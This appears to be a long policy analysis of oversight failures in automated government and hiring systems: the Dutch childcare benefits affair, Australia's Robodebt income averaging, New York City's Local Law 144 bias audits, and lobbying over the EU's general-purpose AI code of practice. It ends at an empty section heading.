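### The Dutch alarms, in order

The House of Representatives had heard about the problem by November 2010, when it passed a motion asking the government to find parents whom dishonest childminding agencies had duped and to recover the money from the agencies rather than from the parents. Ministers answered that the law required the parents to pay. Parents in the same affair wrote to the social affairs minister, Lodewijk Asscher, in 2013 and 2014 about the size of their debts.

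Eva González Pérez, a lawyer for the CAF 11 parents, took their complaint to the National Ombudsman. He twice referred her back to the tax authority's complaints department before opening an investigation in November 2016. In March 2017 the Council of State ruled that the tax authority had broken the rules when it stopped payments in one of these cases. Five days later Sandra Palmen, a legal specialist in the benefits office, advised her managers to compensate the parents, but they did not.

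The Ombudsman published his report that August and also recommended compensation, but could not order it. By then González Pérez had approached Pieter Omtzigt, a Christian Democrat MP, who asked the government whether parents had suffered serious and unnecessary harm. The junior finance minister, Eric Wiebes, replied in September 2017 that there was no evidence of that. He called this answer "idiotic" when he testified under oath three years later.

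Omtzigt and Renske Leijten of the Socialist Party kept asking questions. Leijten said that rank-and-file tax officials had known of the damage and warned about it in vain, according to DutchNews' *Renske Leijten* (2020). Questions from journalists at the newspaper Trouw and the broadcaster RTL Nieuws finally made the tax authority reexamine CAF 11. In June 2019 Wiebes's successor, Menno Snel, accepted that the authority had wrongly treated the parents as suspected fraudsters. The authority still kept seizing money in similar cases until the House insisted in November that it stop.

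In July 2020 the Data Protection Authority found that the tax authority had processed data on nationality unlawfully and in a discriminatory way. The tax authority should have deleted its records of second nationalities in 2014, but in May 2018 it still held them for 1.4 million people, according to NL Times' *Tax Authority discriminated against parents with dual nationality* (2020). The regulator later fined it €2.7 million. The parliamentary inquiry reported in December 2020, and the cabinet resigned the next month, in what DutchNews (2021) called a gesture of responsibility.

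The order matters because the complaints that brought the affair to light were mainly about the recoveries. When González Pérez met tax officials in 2017, she wanted to discuss nationality, but they asked her for more paperwork. Parents knew about their debts but could not see the indicators inside the model, and Amnesty found that journalists, politicians and oversight bodies could not get meaningful information about it either. Fire-alarm oversight eventually exposed the debts, but establishing how the tax authority had used nationality required the power to inspect its files.

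### Robodebt and the average fortnight

Australia's scheme, known as Robodebt, calculated debts by averaging income, without machine learning. The Department of Human Services wanted to recover overpaid benefits going back to 2010. Benefits depended on a person's income in each fortnight, but tax office records gave only the total for a year or a long period of employment. When the department had no payslips, it assumed the person had earned an equal share of that total each fortnight.

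Take a person who works for the first 13 fortnights of the year at A$2,000 a fortnight and claims nothing, then loses the job and receives a benefit for the other 13. To keep the sums simple, suppose the benefit is A$500 a fortnight, a recipient can earn A$100 without losing any of it, and every dollar above that reduces it by 50 cents. The person has no income while unemployed, so A$500 is correct. The department's method spreads the A$26,000 over 26 fortnights:

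average income = 26,000 / 26 = A$1,000 a fortnight

benefit due on that income = 500 − 0.5 × (1,000 − 100) = A$50

alleged debt = 13 × (500 − 50) = A$5,850

The true debt is zero. The same formula gives the right answer for someone with steady earnings, so the method failed worst for people with irregular work, who are also the most likely to need a benefit for part of a year.

This error is easy to understand, and lawyers spotted it before the scheme began in 2015. The Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, received legal advice in November 2014 that averaging "did not accord with legislation". The Royal Commission that later investigated the scheme found no evidence that anyone passed the advice on to Human Services at the time, according to the legal magazine LSJ.

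By the end of 2016 Robodebt was under heavy public criticism, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a government agency's overview of the Commission's report. A Senate committee recommended in June 2017 that the government suspend the program, and a second Senate inquiry began in 2019. The Administrative Appeals Tribunal, where people could challenge a debt, repeatedly ruled against averaging. The scheme continued regardless, as Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes.

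The tribunal's first tier did not publish these decisions, and the department did not appeal them to a higher tier that would have published its rulings. Each decision therefore cancelled one person's debt but left the method in place.

This ended because Deanna Amato, with help from Victoria Legal Aid, challenged her debt in the Federal Court. In November 2019 the government announced that it would stop raising debts from averaged income alone. Days later it conceded that it had no lawful basis for her debt, so it never had to defend averaging in a full hearing.

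| | Netherlands | Australia |
|---|---|---|
| First use | 2009, all-or-nothing recovery; 2013, risk model | July 2015 |
| First legal warning | 2009, state's lawyer prefers a milder reading | November 2014 |
| First alarm in parliament or public | November 2010, House motion | By the end of 2016 |
| First official admission | June 2019, on recovery; July 2020, regulator's finding on nationality | November 2019 |
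| Time from first use | Ten years for recovery, seven for the model | Four years and four months |

### Counting the victims and the cost

About 69,500 Dutch parents came forward as possible victims before the deadline at the end of 2023, according to a progress report on the government's publications site, Officiële Bekendmakingen. Officials had assessed nearly all of them by the end of 2025. Recognized victims get at least €30,000 each, and the average is about €40,400, the government told the Dutch Senate (Eerste Kamer, 2026). It had paid slightly more than €1.7 billion by then, which implies about 42,000 recognized victims.

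The whole compensation operation has a budget approaching €12 billion, according to NPO Radio 1's *Staatssecretaris toeslagenaffaire Palmen wil zichzelf overbodig maken*. Sandra Palmen, now the junior minister in charge, advised compensating the first few hundred families in 2017, but her managers ignored her. Parents can also claim for further damage, such as lost health. The foundation that handles most of these claims was closing about 300 a month in September 2026, but needed to close 675 a month to meet the government's target of the end of 2027, according to Dagblad010's *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in* (2026). In July the government also had to answer MPs' questions about possible overcompensation.

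The state's bill may still grow. In November 2026, a court in The Hague ruled that the state had also acted unlawfully toward one victim's children, because it could have foreseen that years of demands on their mother would harm them (van Arendonk, 2026, *Rechter oordeelt*).

In Australia the government wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, The New Daily (2023) reports. Counts are higher if they include people who received a demand but did not pay, and the Prime Minister has referred to more than 500,000 victims. A 2020 settlement was worth A$1.2 billion, mostly in refunds and cancelled debts, with only A$112 million in extra money for victims. Lawyers reopened it after the Royal Commission uncovered new evidence. In June 2026 the Federal Court approved a further A$548.5 million, including A$475 million for about 125,000 people, an average of A$3,800 each. That brought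 the total cost to more than A$2.4 billion, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026). In September Parliament passed a law to stop the payments from counting as income and reducing recipients' benefits.

### Why it took so long

Ignorance of technology cannot explain Robodebt. The public, the tribunal and the Senate committee all had what they needed to understand the mistake, and the scheme still ran for nearly three years after criticism became widespread. Such ignorance explains only part of the Dutch affair, because officials could have applied the all-or-nothing rule with pen and paper.

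Perhaps the victims did not matter enough to politicians. Dutch parents with low incomes or immigrant backgrounds suffered disproportionately, and welfare recipients in Australia had little power either. The Dutch parents lacked political weight partly because they were suspected of fraud. The first parliamentary inquiry found that officials often presented their cases to ministers as fraud, and a second concluded in 2024 that MPs and the press had created a hype about fraud, as DutchNews' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024) reports. In early 2014, by contrast, Frans Weekers, then the junior finance minister, resigned after a new rule about bank accounts delayed benefit payments to many people. Benefit recipients could evidently bring down a minister when there were many of them and nobody thought they were cheating.

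Officials also withheld what they knew. The Royal Commission's preface, which Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints, describes "dishonesty and collusion" to hide the scheme's lack of a legal basis. The Commission found that Scott Morrison, the social services minister when the scheme was designed and later prime minister, "allowed Cabinet to be misled" by not asking why a warning that averaging needed new legislation had disappeared. Morrison rejects this finding completely, according to The New Daily's *Scott Morrison rejects findings he misled government during Robodebt inception* (2023).

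In the Netherlands, Palmen's memo went missing from the management team's files. Officials included it in a June 2019 briefing for Snel but left it out of the next version. MPs received it in October 2020 without its most important passages, and got the full text only after a member of the inquiry read those passages aloud at a hearing. Several ministers testified that the tax authority routinely kept politically important information from them. That testimony suited them, since it made them look ignorant instead of negligent, but what happened to the memo supports it.

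Concealment explains more of the delay in Australia than in the Netherlands. The Australian scheme had no legal basis, and its defenders needed to hide that. The highest Dutch administrative court upheld all-or-nothing recovery until October 2019, so officials could openly defend the harshest part of the system. The Ombudsman's report was also public, yet Snel still regarded CAF 11 as an isolated case for more than a year after reading it.

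The two schemes were most alike in that each agency asserted a debt and left the recipient to disprove it, in Australia with payslips that could be years old. Dutch parents were worse off in one respect, because the tax authority often would not tell them which document was missing. To the agencies, a complaint then looked like a failure to supply paperwork, and someone who gave up and paid looked like a successful recovery. American lenders, by contrast, must give specific reasons when they refuse someone a loan. Most Robodebt victims would have seen the error at once if they had been told, "We assumed you earned A$1,000 in every fortnight of the year."

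This seems the best explanation for the number of victims, though it does not explain everything that followed. After tribunals and an ombudsman had found fault, the remaining delay occurred because they could not force a change to the whole system, and the ministers who could did not ask how many other cases there were. Because both affairs became national scandals, we cannot use them to judge how often similar warnings go unnoticed.

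### Registers and reforms

The Dutch government replaced all-or-nothing recovery with proportionate repayment in December 2019. Three years later it opened a public register of algorithms, where agencies describe the systems they use and their purposes. Amnesty had called for a detailed register in 2021. No law required agencies to use the register when it opened, and in October 2024 the Netherlands Court of Audit found that only 5 percent of the 433 AI systems it counted in central government were listed.

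Even a complete register would not tell a parent that a model had selected her application. It would be more useful to intermediaries such as journalists and MPs, who in 2017 could not have known there was a model to ask about. Its usefulness also depends on agencies describing their own systems accurately, which the tax authority did not reliably do even in answers to parliament.

In 2025, the Data Protection Authority examined algorithms that the tax authority uses to check returns, among other things. Journalists reported that it had found more than 50 of them illegal. The tax authority considered this exaggerated, because the regulator's letter only expressed serious doubts about whether they complied with the law. *How the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens became a consultant to the Internal Revenue Service* (2025), from the digital-rights group Bits of Freedom, criticized the regulator for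 acting as an adviser. Five years after the scandal, the regulator was still finding systems of doubtful legality and had not forced the tax authority to concede the point.

The Australian Royal Commission reported in July 2023, after hearing 115 witnesses. *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (barnoldlaw, 2023) reports that the commission called Robodebt "crude and cruel" and also criticized two bodies that should have been monitoring the scheme, the Commonwealth Ombudsman's office and the information commissioner's office. A sealed chapter recommended criminal and civil investigations of individuals. Canberra Daily's *Revealed* reports that those investigations had all ended by the time the public could read the chapter.

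A new tribunal replaced the old one in October 2024 and must publish decisions that raise significant points of law, which makes it harder for an agency to lose the same argument repeatedly in private. Outsiders cannot easily judge whether officials are now more willing to pass on unwelcome legal advice. The government accepted all 56 of the Commission's formal recommendations, at least in principle. However, it rejected the Commission's closing suggestion to end the blanket exemption of cabinet documents from freedom-of-information requests, although the Robodebt proposal had reached ministers in such documents.

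## New York City's law on audits of hiring software

No outsider routinely checked the Dutch and Australian debt calculations before the demands went out. New York City tried to create such a check for hiring software with Local Law 144, which the City Council passed in November 2021. The law requires employers that use certain tools to have an independent auditor test them for bias every year, and to publish the results. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) describes it as the first law anywhere to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. A rejected applicant cannot compare thousands of other applications to look for bias, but could in principle read an auditor's score.

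### What the law requires

City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) applies to an "automated employment decision tool", which it defines as software that uses machine learning, statistics or similar techniques to produce a score, classification or recommendation. The software must also "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making" about whom to hire or promote. A program that ranks applications for interview can qualify, but a spreadsheet does not.

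An employer may use such a tool only if an auditor has tested it within the past year. The employer must post a summary of the results on its website. At least ten business days before using the tool, it must tell applicants who live in the city that the tool will be used and which characteristics it will assess. Applicants can ask for a different selection process, but the employer does not have to offer one. Fines are up to $500 for a first violation and between $500 and $1,500 for later ones, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation.

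The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) held two rounds of public comment on the detailed rules and began enforcing the law on July 5, 2023, almost 20 months after the Council's vote.

### The impact ratio

For a tool that selects people, the auditor first works out each group's selection rate, which is the share of its applicants who go forward. The impact ratio compares that rate with the rate of the most successful group:

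impact ratio = group's selection rate / highest group's selection rate

The table shows five of the seven groups in an invented example from DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023).

| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 797 | 412 | 51.7% | 1.00 |
| Hispanic or Latino | 408 | 204 | 50.0% | 0.97 |
| Asian | 616 | 302 | 49.0% | 0.95 |
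| Native American or Alaska Native | 41 | 18 | 43.9% | 0.85 |
| Black or African American | 390 | 170 | 43.6% | 0.84 |

The auditor repeats the calculation for men and women, and for combinations of race and sex, such as Black women. The law does not require the same test for age or disability.

Under a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule, federal regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. Every group in the table passes. But Local Law 144 sets no minimum, and DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a guide for employers, confirms that the law requires no action after a bad result. In the department's other example, a program scores applicants for "culture fit" and Asian women get a ratio of 0.33. An employer could publish that figure and keep using the program without breaking this law, though it might be breaking laws against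 discrimination. Illinois took a more direct approach in January 2026 by prohibiting discriminatory uses of AI in employment decisions (Cunningham and Witt, 2026).

A good ratio can also mislead when data are missing. The example in the table leaves out 250 people whose sex or race the employer did not know. If just 22 of them were rejected Black applicants, the Black selection rate would fall to 170 out of 412, or 41.3 percent, and the ratio would drop below 0.8. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) found that most published audit results complied with the four-fifths rule, but that many tools could fail it once missing data were accounted for.

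The auditor may also leave out any group that makes up less than 2 percent of the data. The 41 Native American applicants in the example are 1.6 percent of the total, so the auditor could omit their ratio from the summary. In the audits that Wright and colleagues examined, a fifth of the ratios were missing for this reason, mostly those of Indigenous groups.

The audit has a further weakness for tools that give scores, because the auditor only measures the share of each group that scores above the median. Suppose half the men and half the women do so, but those men all score 90 and those women all score 60. The impact ratio is a perfect 1.00, yet an employer that interviews only people with scores above 80 will interview no women.

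### How an employer can decide it is exempt

The words "substantially assist" could cover almost any score that a recruiter takes seriously. The department's first draft of the rules, in September 2022, narrowed the phrase to cases where the employer relied on the score alone, gave it more weight than any other criterion, or used it to "overrule or modify" a conclusion reached in another way. The second draft, in December, deleted "or modify", and the final rule kept that deletion.

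If an employer gives a software score 40 percent of the weight in choosing candidates, and a résumé review and a test 30 percent each, the software needs an audit. If the employer changes the weights to 30, 35 and 35, the same software falls outside the law. Moving someone down a shortlist because of a low score would probably have been covered by the word "modify", but may not be covered by "overrule". Applicants cannot see these weights, and the employer does not have to register its decision that the law does not apply.

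Industry lobbying helped shape both this definition and the omission of age and disability, according to research by Groves, Metcalf and colleagues that Gerchick and colleagues summarize. The department said its changes responded to comments from employers, employment agencies, law firms, software developers and advocacy groups, but did not specify who had asked for which change. The software company Workday, the human resources association SHRM and the New York Civil Liberties Union were among those that commented on the second draft, in comments collected in DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)*.

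Businesses did not get everything they wanted. The hospital group NYU Langone, which had received 368,536 applications for 12,796 posted positions in a year, asked the department to consider exempting health care, but got no exemption. The final rule also widened the definition of machine learning. The wider definition mattered less than the test of how much weight a score carries, because that test lets an employer avoid an audit whatever technique its software uses.

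### Eighteen audits from 391 employers

In the autumn of 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 Cornell University students look for the audits. The researchers drew a random sample of 391 employers from a list made up mostly of firms that had hired recent Cornell graduates. The students searched each employer's website and job listings for up to 30 minutes, as a determined applicant might, but did not apply for jobs. The researchers then checked the students' findings and asked the employers what the students had missed.

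The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Of the 267 employers then advertising jobs in New York City, 14 had posted an audit report and 12 a notice. The sample overrepresents professional jobs, and the students could not see notices that employers emailed to people after they applied. Still, if trained searchers struggled to find these documents, few job seekers are likely to come across them.

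The study found no published audit for 95 percent of employers, but it cannot show how many of them broke the law. An employer with no published audit may not use such software, may have decided that its software falls outside the definition, or may be hiding a bad result. The researchers call this "null compliance", meaning that an outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer has obeyed the law. Eighteen employers had published audits, which would be 100 percent of those using covered tools if no others used them, but only 6 percent if 300 did. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

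The published results also looked suspiciously good. Only nine of 386 impact ratios were below 0.8, although auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that threshold. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post it. This may be a sensible choice, because fines under Local Law 144 for an unlawful tool are at most $547,500 a year, while a published ratio of 0.6 could become evidence in a much more expensive discrimination suit.

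Gerchick and colleagues spent more than a year searching and by November 2024 had found 44 reports covering 116 audits. These included audits for about 2 percent of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue. According to an industry report, more than 98 percent of those companies use software to track applicants, though not all such software makes the kind of recommendation that the law covers.

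### The Comptroller checks the enforcer

The New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, examined the department's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective" in a December 2025 report. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* explains that the problems concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and how employers had posted the results.

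All 32 companies had already published audits, and the department had taken their names from lists compiled by Cornell researchers and the American Civil Liberties Union. The comparison therefore shows how carefully the department read the documents it reviewed, but not how many employers had published nothing when they should have, which is probably the larger problem.

The department relied on complaints to find those employers, but when the Comptroller's staff phoned the city's 311 hotline with test complaints, 75 percent of the calls never reached the department. One caller was told to complain to the employer. Even a caller who got through would have had difficulty, because the department's guide asks complainants for the name and type of the tool. Applicants would normally learn from the notice that an employer uses such a tool, so the employers that break the law by sending no notice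 are the hardest to report.

Vilda Vera Mayuga, then the department's commissioner, had told the City Council in June 2025 that the department had not received a significant number of complaints. In *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* (2025), she also said that it was not an expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources to make up for this. These are fair excuses for a slow start, but they are a weaker defense of the department's later claim that it saw no evidence of widespread violations, since it had hardly looked for any.

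The department accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to route complaints properly, track when annual audits are due and consult the city's technology office. But it declined to investigate why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding unreported violations, or to fully investigate the potential violations the Comptroller had identified.

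Mayor Zohran Mamdani took office in January 2026 and appointed a new commissioner, whose first priorities were hidden fees and subscriptions that are hard to cancel, according to Gibson Dunn's *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership*. The City Council has since ordered a study of how algorithmic and hiring tools affect employees, through *Local Law 25 of 2026*. The city has a similar weakness in overseeing its own software. Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance* reported in September 2026 that the city relied on agencies to declare which AI tools they use.

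### Who pays the auditor

Under Local Law 144, the employer or the software vendor chooses the auditor and pays the fee. An auditor may not work for or hold a financial interest in either one, or have helped develop the tool. These rules exclude obvious conflicts of interest, but auditors still want to be rehired, and one known for harsh reports may lose clients to a more lenient rival. Clients can switch easily because the city does not approve or license auditors.

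An auditor can please a client without lying, because the rules leave room to choose the period the data cover, to combine data from several employers and, where real data are too scarce, to use test data, for which the department has set no standards. In January 2023, one member of the public warned the department that auditors were an industry with its own economic interests, and that the city was proposing to regulate everyone in the market except them.

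Other industries have the same problem. Public companies pay the accountants who audit them, and Enron's auditor approved its accounts for years before the company collapsed in 2001. Congress responded by creating a board to inspect these auditors and by requiring directors independent of management to hire them. Credit rating agencies earn most of their fees from the issuers of the bonds they rate, and before the 2008 financial crisis they gave top ratings to many mortgage securities that later failed. Both industries have had far more supervision than New York's bias auditors, but it did not always prevent failure.

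An experiment in India suggests that changing who pays auditors can help. In Gujarat, factories chose and paid the firms that measured their pollution, and the reported readings tended to fall just below the legal limit. Esther Duflo and colleagues assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them from a central fund and had other inspectors recheck some of their readings. The auditors then reported more truthfully, and the factories cut their pollution. Because the experiment changed several things at once, it does not show how much the source of payment alone mattered.

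Better-paid or more independent auditors would not solve New York's other problem. The public learns nothing from even an honest audit if the employer doesn't publish it.

### What a first law can build

Defenders of the law can argue that it should not be judged on its first two years. Before 2023 there was little demand for bias audits of hiring software and almost no public record of their results. Now firms do this work, and practising auditors have proposed common methods in *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024). Wright and colleagues, who criticise the law, think its most promising effect is to make employers consider what their tools do. One employer told them it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York.

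Much of the evidence against the law comes from documents that employers published because of it, including the impact ratios that researchers have criticized. These documents are easily lost. The city keeps no central collection, and Gerchick and colleagues found that employers and auditors often replaced an old audit with a new one at the same web address. For *Auditing Work*, Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 experts and practitioners and concluded that the law had failed to create an effective auditing regime.

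It is also unclear whether the law has reduced discrimination. If an employer abandons its software, a person reads the applications instead, and the law doesn't require an audit of that person's decisions. Another member of the public told the department that recruiters typically glance at a résumé for ten seconds and keep no record of why they rejected it. If employers also published selection rates for human screening, applicants could compare them with the rates for software.

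The most important change would be to stop employers from deciding for themselves that they are exempt. Wright and colleagues propose covering any system that scores or ranks job seekers, regardless of how much weight the employer claims to give the results. Everyone who uses such a system would then have to publish an audit, and anyone could report a missing audit as a violation.

Auditors also need access to the tools. Vendors usually hold the model and its training data, and often neither the employer nor its auditor can inspect them directly. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) points out that the city's rules leave auditors to decide how they get access, what evidence they collect and how they interpret it. The city could regulate local employers more easily than software companies elsewhere, so a state or national law would be better able to fix this.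 Illinois will require independent audits of frontier developers from 2028, which puts the duty on the companies that build the systems.

Finally, someone has to look for employers that disclose nothing. The department could start by asking the city's large employers which hiring tools they use and how they weigh the scores. This would take staff time, but the department would not need to understand machine learning or rely on rejected applicants guessing that a computer was involved.

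## The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI

The European Union (EU) delegated much more than New York's council, which passed a definition and let a city department narrow it. The EU's AI Act, which entered into force on August 1, 2024, obliges companies that build the most powerful models to control "systemic risks", but it defines those risks only broadly and says little about how to control them. Thirteen unelected experts filled in most of the detail. The case is therefore a test of both technocratic capture, in which such experts decide questions of value, and the more familiar problem of industry influence.

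### What the Act left for later

The Act has one set of rules for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as hiring and credit scoring, and another for general-purpose models like those behind ChatGPT. Legislators had been working on the first set for more than a year when ChatGPT came out in November 2022. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), general-purpose AI entered the negotiations so late that the provisions on it lacked detail. Formal technical standards, the usual route, were too slow for the Act's timetable, so legislators called for a code of practice.

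The Act itself requires developers of the most powerful models to test them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and secure the models against attack. It presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. It doesn't specify which tests a developer should run or how much risk is too much.

Several bodies had to work out the details of the EU's AI Act. The AI Office, a unit of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models. CEN and CENELEC, two private associations of national standards bodies, write technical standards for high-risk systems. Independent chairs wrote the code of practice under the AI Office's direction.

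The code has less legal force than an official standard. If a company follows a standard, regulators must presume that it complies with the corresponding part of the Act. Signatories to the code get no such presumption, as Mishcon de Reya's *The General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* (2025) points out, although the Commission promised them less paperwork and more legal certainty. A developer that doesn't sign has the same duties under the Act and must show in some other way that it meets them.

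### Ten months of drafting

The Commission appointed the thirteen experts, including the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, to lead four working groups on transparency and copyright, risk assessment, technical safeguards, and company governance. Work began on September 30, 2024, and the experts published drafts on November 14, December 19 and March 11, 2025. They took written comments on the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) until March 30. The Act had set a deadline of May 2, but the final text appeared on July 10. The Commission and the AI Board, where national governments sit, approved it in August.

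Euronews (2025) reported that about 1,000 participants could comment. The companies that build the models also had separate workshops with the chairs. *Coded for Privileged Access*, an April 2025 investigation by the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, gives the fullest account of these workshops. Fifteen American companies made up nearly half of the reported invitation list. Some 350 other organizations, including rights groups, publishers, universities and smaller firms, could not attend. Sources told the investigators that participants never received the promised minutes.

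In the larger meetings, participants submitted questions beforehand and voted on one another's, and the AI Office normally considered the ten most popular. Participants could react with emojis but could not unmute themselves or type comments. Nicole Pfister Fetz of the European Writers' Council asked for a list of participants and didn't get one, so she wrote down the names she saw on screen and looked them up to find allies. Civil society groups got their own workshop only after the third draft. According to one participant, officials said at that point that only minor changes were still possible.

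Google, by contrast, complained to the Commission in January 2025 that other participants heavily outnumbered developers, which was true by headcount. Meeting developers separately also made sense, because only they can say whether a proposed test would work on their systems. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain thought the arrangement could be seen as a compromise, because the Act didn't oblige the Commission to include civil society. But other participants could not read the minutes, and none of these points explains why.

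Corporate Europe Observatory campaigns against corporate lobbying and relied partly on anonymous sources, so its judgments need some caution. But its claims about who could attend which meeting are specific, and the Commission had not answered its questions by the time of publication. Nemitz and Oueslati wrote in a critical opinion article, *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (June 2025), that the Commission was again giving a few leading American companies privileged access as the text neared completion.

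The Commission had also hired three consultancies to help run the process. Wavestone, the lead firm, had won a partner award from Microsoft in 2024. Intellera belonged to Accenture, which works with several model developers. The third, the think tank CEPS, had Apple, Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft as paying members. Insiders said the consultants prepared meetings and summarized comments, so they did not write the rules, but a summary can affect which objections a busy chair notices. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management, told the investigators that such ties were legal and not automatically a conflict of interest, but could be a problem for democratic representation. Table.Media's *GPAI Code of Conduct* (2025) reports that the campaign groups took the matter to the European Ombudswoman in June 2025.

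### From the second draft to the final code

Because the chairs published their drafts, outsiders could see what changed. Two of the most disputed changes concerned discrimination and copyright.

| Subject | Second draft, December 2024 | Third draft, March 2025 | Final code, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large-scale, illegal discrimination | A systemic risk that signatories must assess | One of several other risks for potential consideration | Not one of the four named systemic risks, but signatories must consider fundamental rights when they look for others |
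| Copyright in datasets obtained from others | The developer carries out "copyright due diligence" | The developer makes "reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information" | No separate measure |

The final code names four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Google and Microsoft had both asked, in identical wording, for assessment of discrimination risks to become optional, according to lobbying papers that Corporate Europe Observatory obtained. The third draft made it optional.

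The dispute was over whether discrimination fits the Act's definition of systemic risk, which can be read either way. The risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of the most advanced models, and it must have a large effect on the EU market or on such things as public safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Discrimination arguably fails the first condition, because much simpler software also discriminates, as the Dutch tax authority's model did. But it arguably belongs on the list, because the definition mentions fundamental rights and because a bias in one widely used model could spread to thousands of products.

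A computer scientist can estimate how often a model treats two groups differently, but whether that harm deserves the same mandatory attention as a cyberattack is a question of values. An elected body could have debated and voted on it, but the chairs settled it between one draft and the next. The identical wording suggests that two competitors coordinated their lobbying, but it doesn't prove that their lobbying caused the change. The chairs may have found the legal argument convincing or wanted companies to concentrate on catastrophic risks, which would make this technocratic capture but not regulatory capture.

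Elected legislators later decided part of a related question themselves. In April 2025, civil society groups protested in 5Rights Foundation's *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025) that the third draft had also made measures against child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images voluntary. An amendment to the Act has since banned AI systems that generate such material, effective December 2, 2026. The amendment shows that a legislature can correct its experts when voters easily recognize the harm.

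Companies also resisted external evaluation, in which outsiders test a model before its release, although one participant said this resistance was "nothing compared to" the fight over copyright. The final code nevertheless kept external evaluation for the most powerful models, with two exceptions. A developer can skip it if the model is as safe as one already assessed, or if the developer searched early enough and found no qualified evaluator. The developer still chooses the evaluator, as employers do in New York.

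### Complaints from both directions

Eight current and former members of the European Parliament, including negotiators of the Act, wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, expressing "great concern" about the third draft. They considered it undemocratic to use a code to narrow a law that elected legislators had agreed. They knew better than almost anyone what the Parliament had meant, but they had no vote on the code. Members of Parliament could write letters, question the commissioner or, in the extreme case, dismiss the entire Commission.

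Meta called the code's second draft "regulatory overreach", and Google and Microsoft argued that it went beyond the AI Act. *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, a lobbying paper in the German parliament's register, warned of "overly prescriptive, unnecessary and possibly dangerous rules" and described the working groups as led by members of civil society. The US government also sent a letter calling the code too burdensome.

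The companies objected to the burden, while the legislators objected to who had decided the code's requirements. The legislators' complaint could have been justified even if the requirements were perfectly judged, so complaints from both sides do not show that the code struck a fair balance.

Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the code, according to EPR's *Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Other Tech Corporations Sign Code of Practice*. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

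Because companies could refuse to sign the code, they had bargaining power while the chairs were drafting it. One civil society participant told Corporate Europe Observatory that the code would be "a joke" without the big developers, so the drafters wanted to give them enough to get their signatures. The companies' power was limited because a developer that refuses to sign is still bound by the Act, and the Commission could have imposed its own common rules if the code had failed. Companies therefore signed partly to avoid less predictable alternatives.

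### Private standards and a postponed law

The standards for high-risk systems have attracted less attention than the code, though they may affect more people. *Bias Baked In*, a January 2025 report by Corporate Europe Observatory, counted 143 members on the joint CEN and CENELEC committee for AI, with 55 percent from companies and consultancies and 9 percent from civil society.

The count is a reasonable measure of who has time to draft, but a less useful measure of who decides, since national standards bodies cast the formal votes and some consultants may have no particular loyalty to large technology firms. Still, a committee that meets for years suits organizations that can pay someone to attend, and its members have to turn words such as "fairness" and "human oversight" into technical specifications. In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, Rost (2026) compared six ways of governing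 AI and judged that the Act had the strongest democratic authorization, but that the standards process lacked it. Rost acknowledges that these are one author's ratings.

The standards were also late. The main rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay as part of its Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to the EU's digital laws. It argued that companies could not reasonably comply before the standards existed. The amendment on AI became law in July 2026 and postponed the rules to December 2, 2027. For AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as machinery, the new date is August 2, 2028.

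Governments were also behind. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that by March 2026 only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission which authority would be their single point of contact, though the deadline was the previous August. A job applicant rejected by an algorithm in 2026 therefore has to wait at least another year for the Act's main protections.

The delay shows a problem with delegation other than bias. A private committee missed its deadlines, which became a reason to suspend a law that a parliament had passed. But the postponement was more democratic than the drafting of the standards, because the Parliament and national governments had to approve it. Voters who have heard of the postponement and dislike it know who is responsible.

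### How experts think companies gain influence

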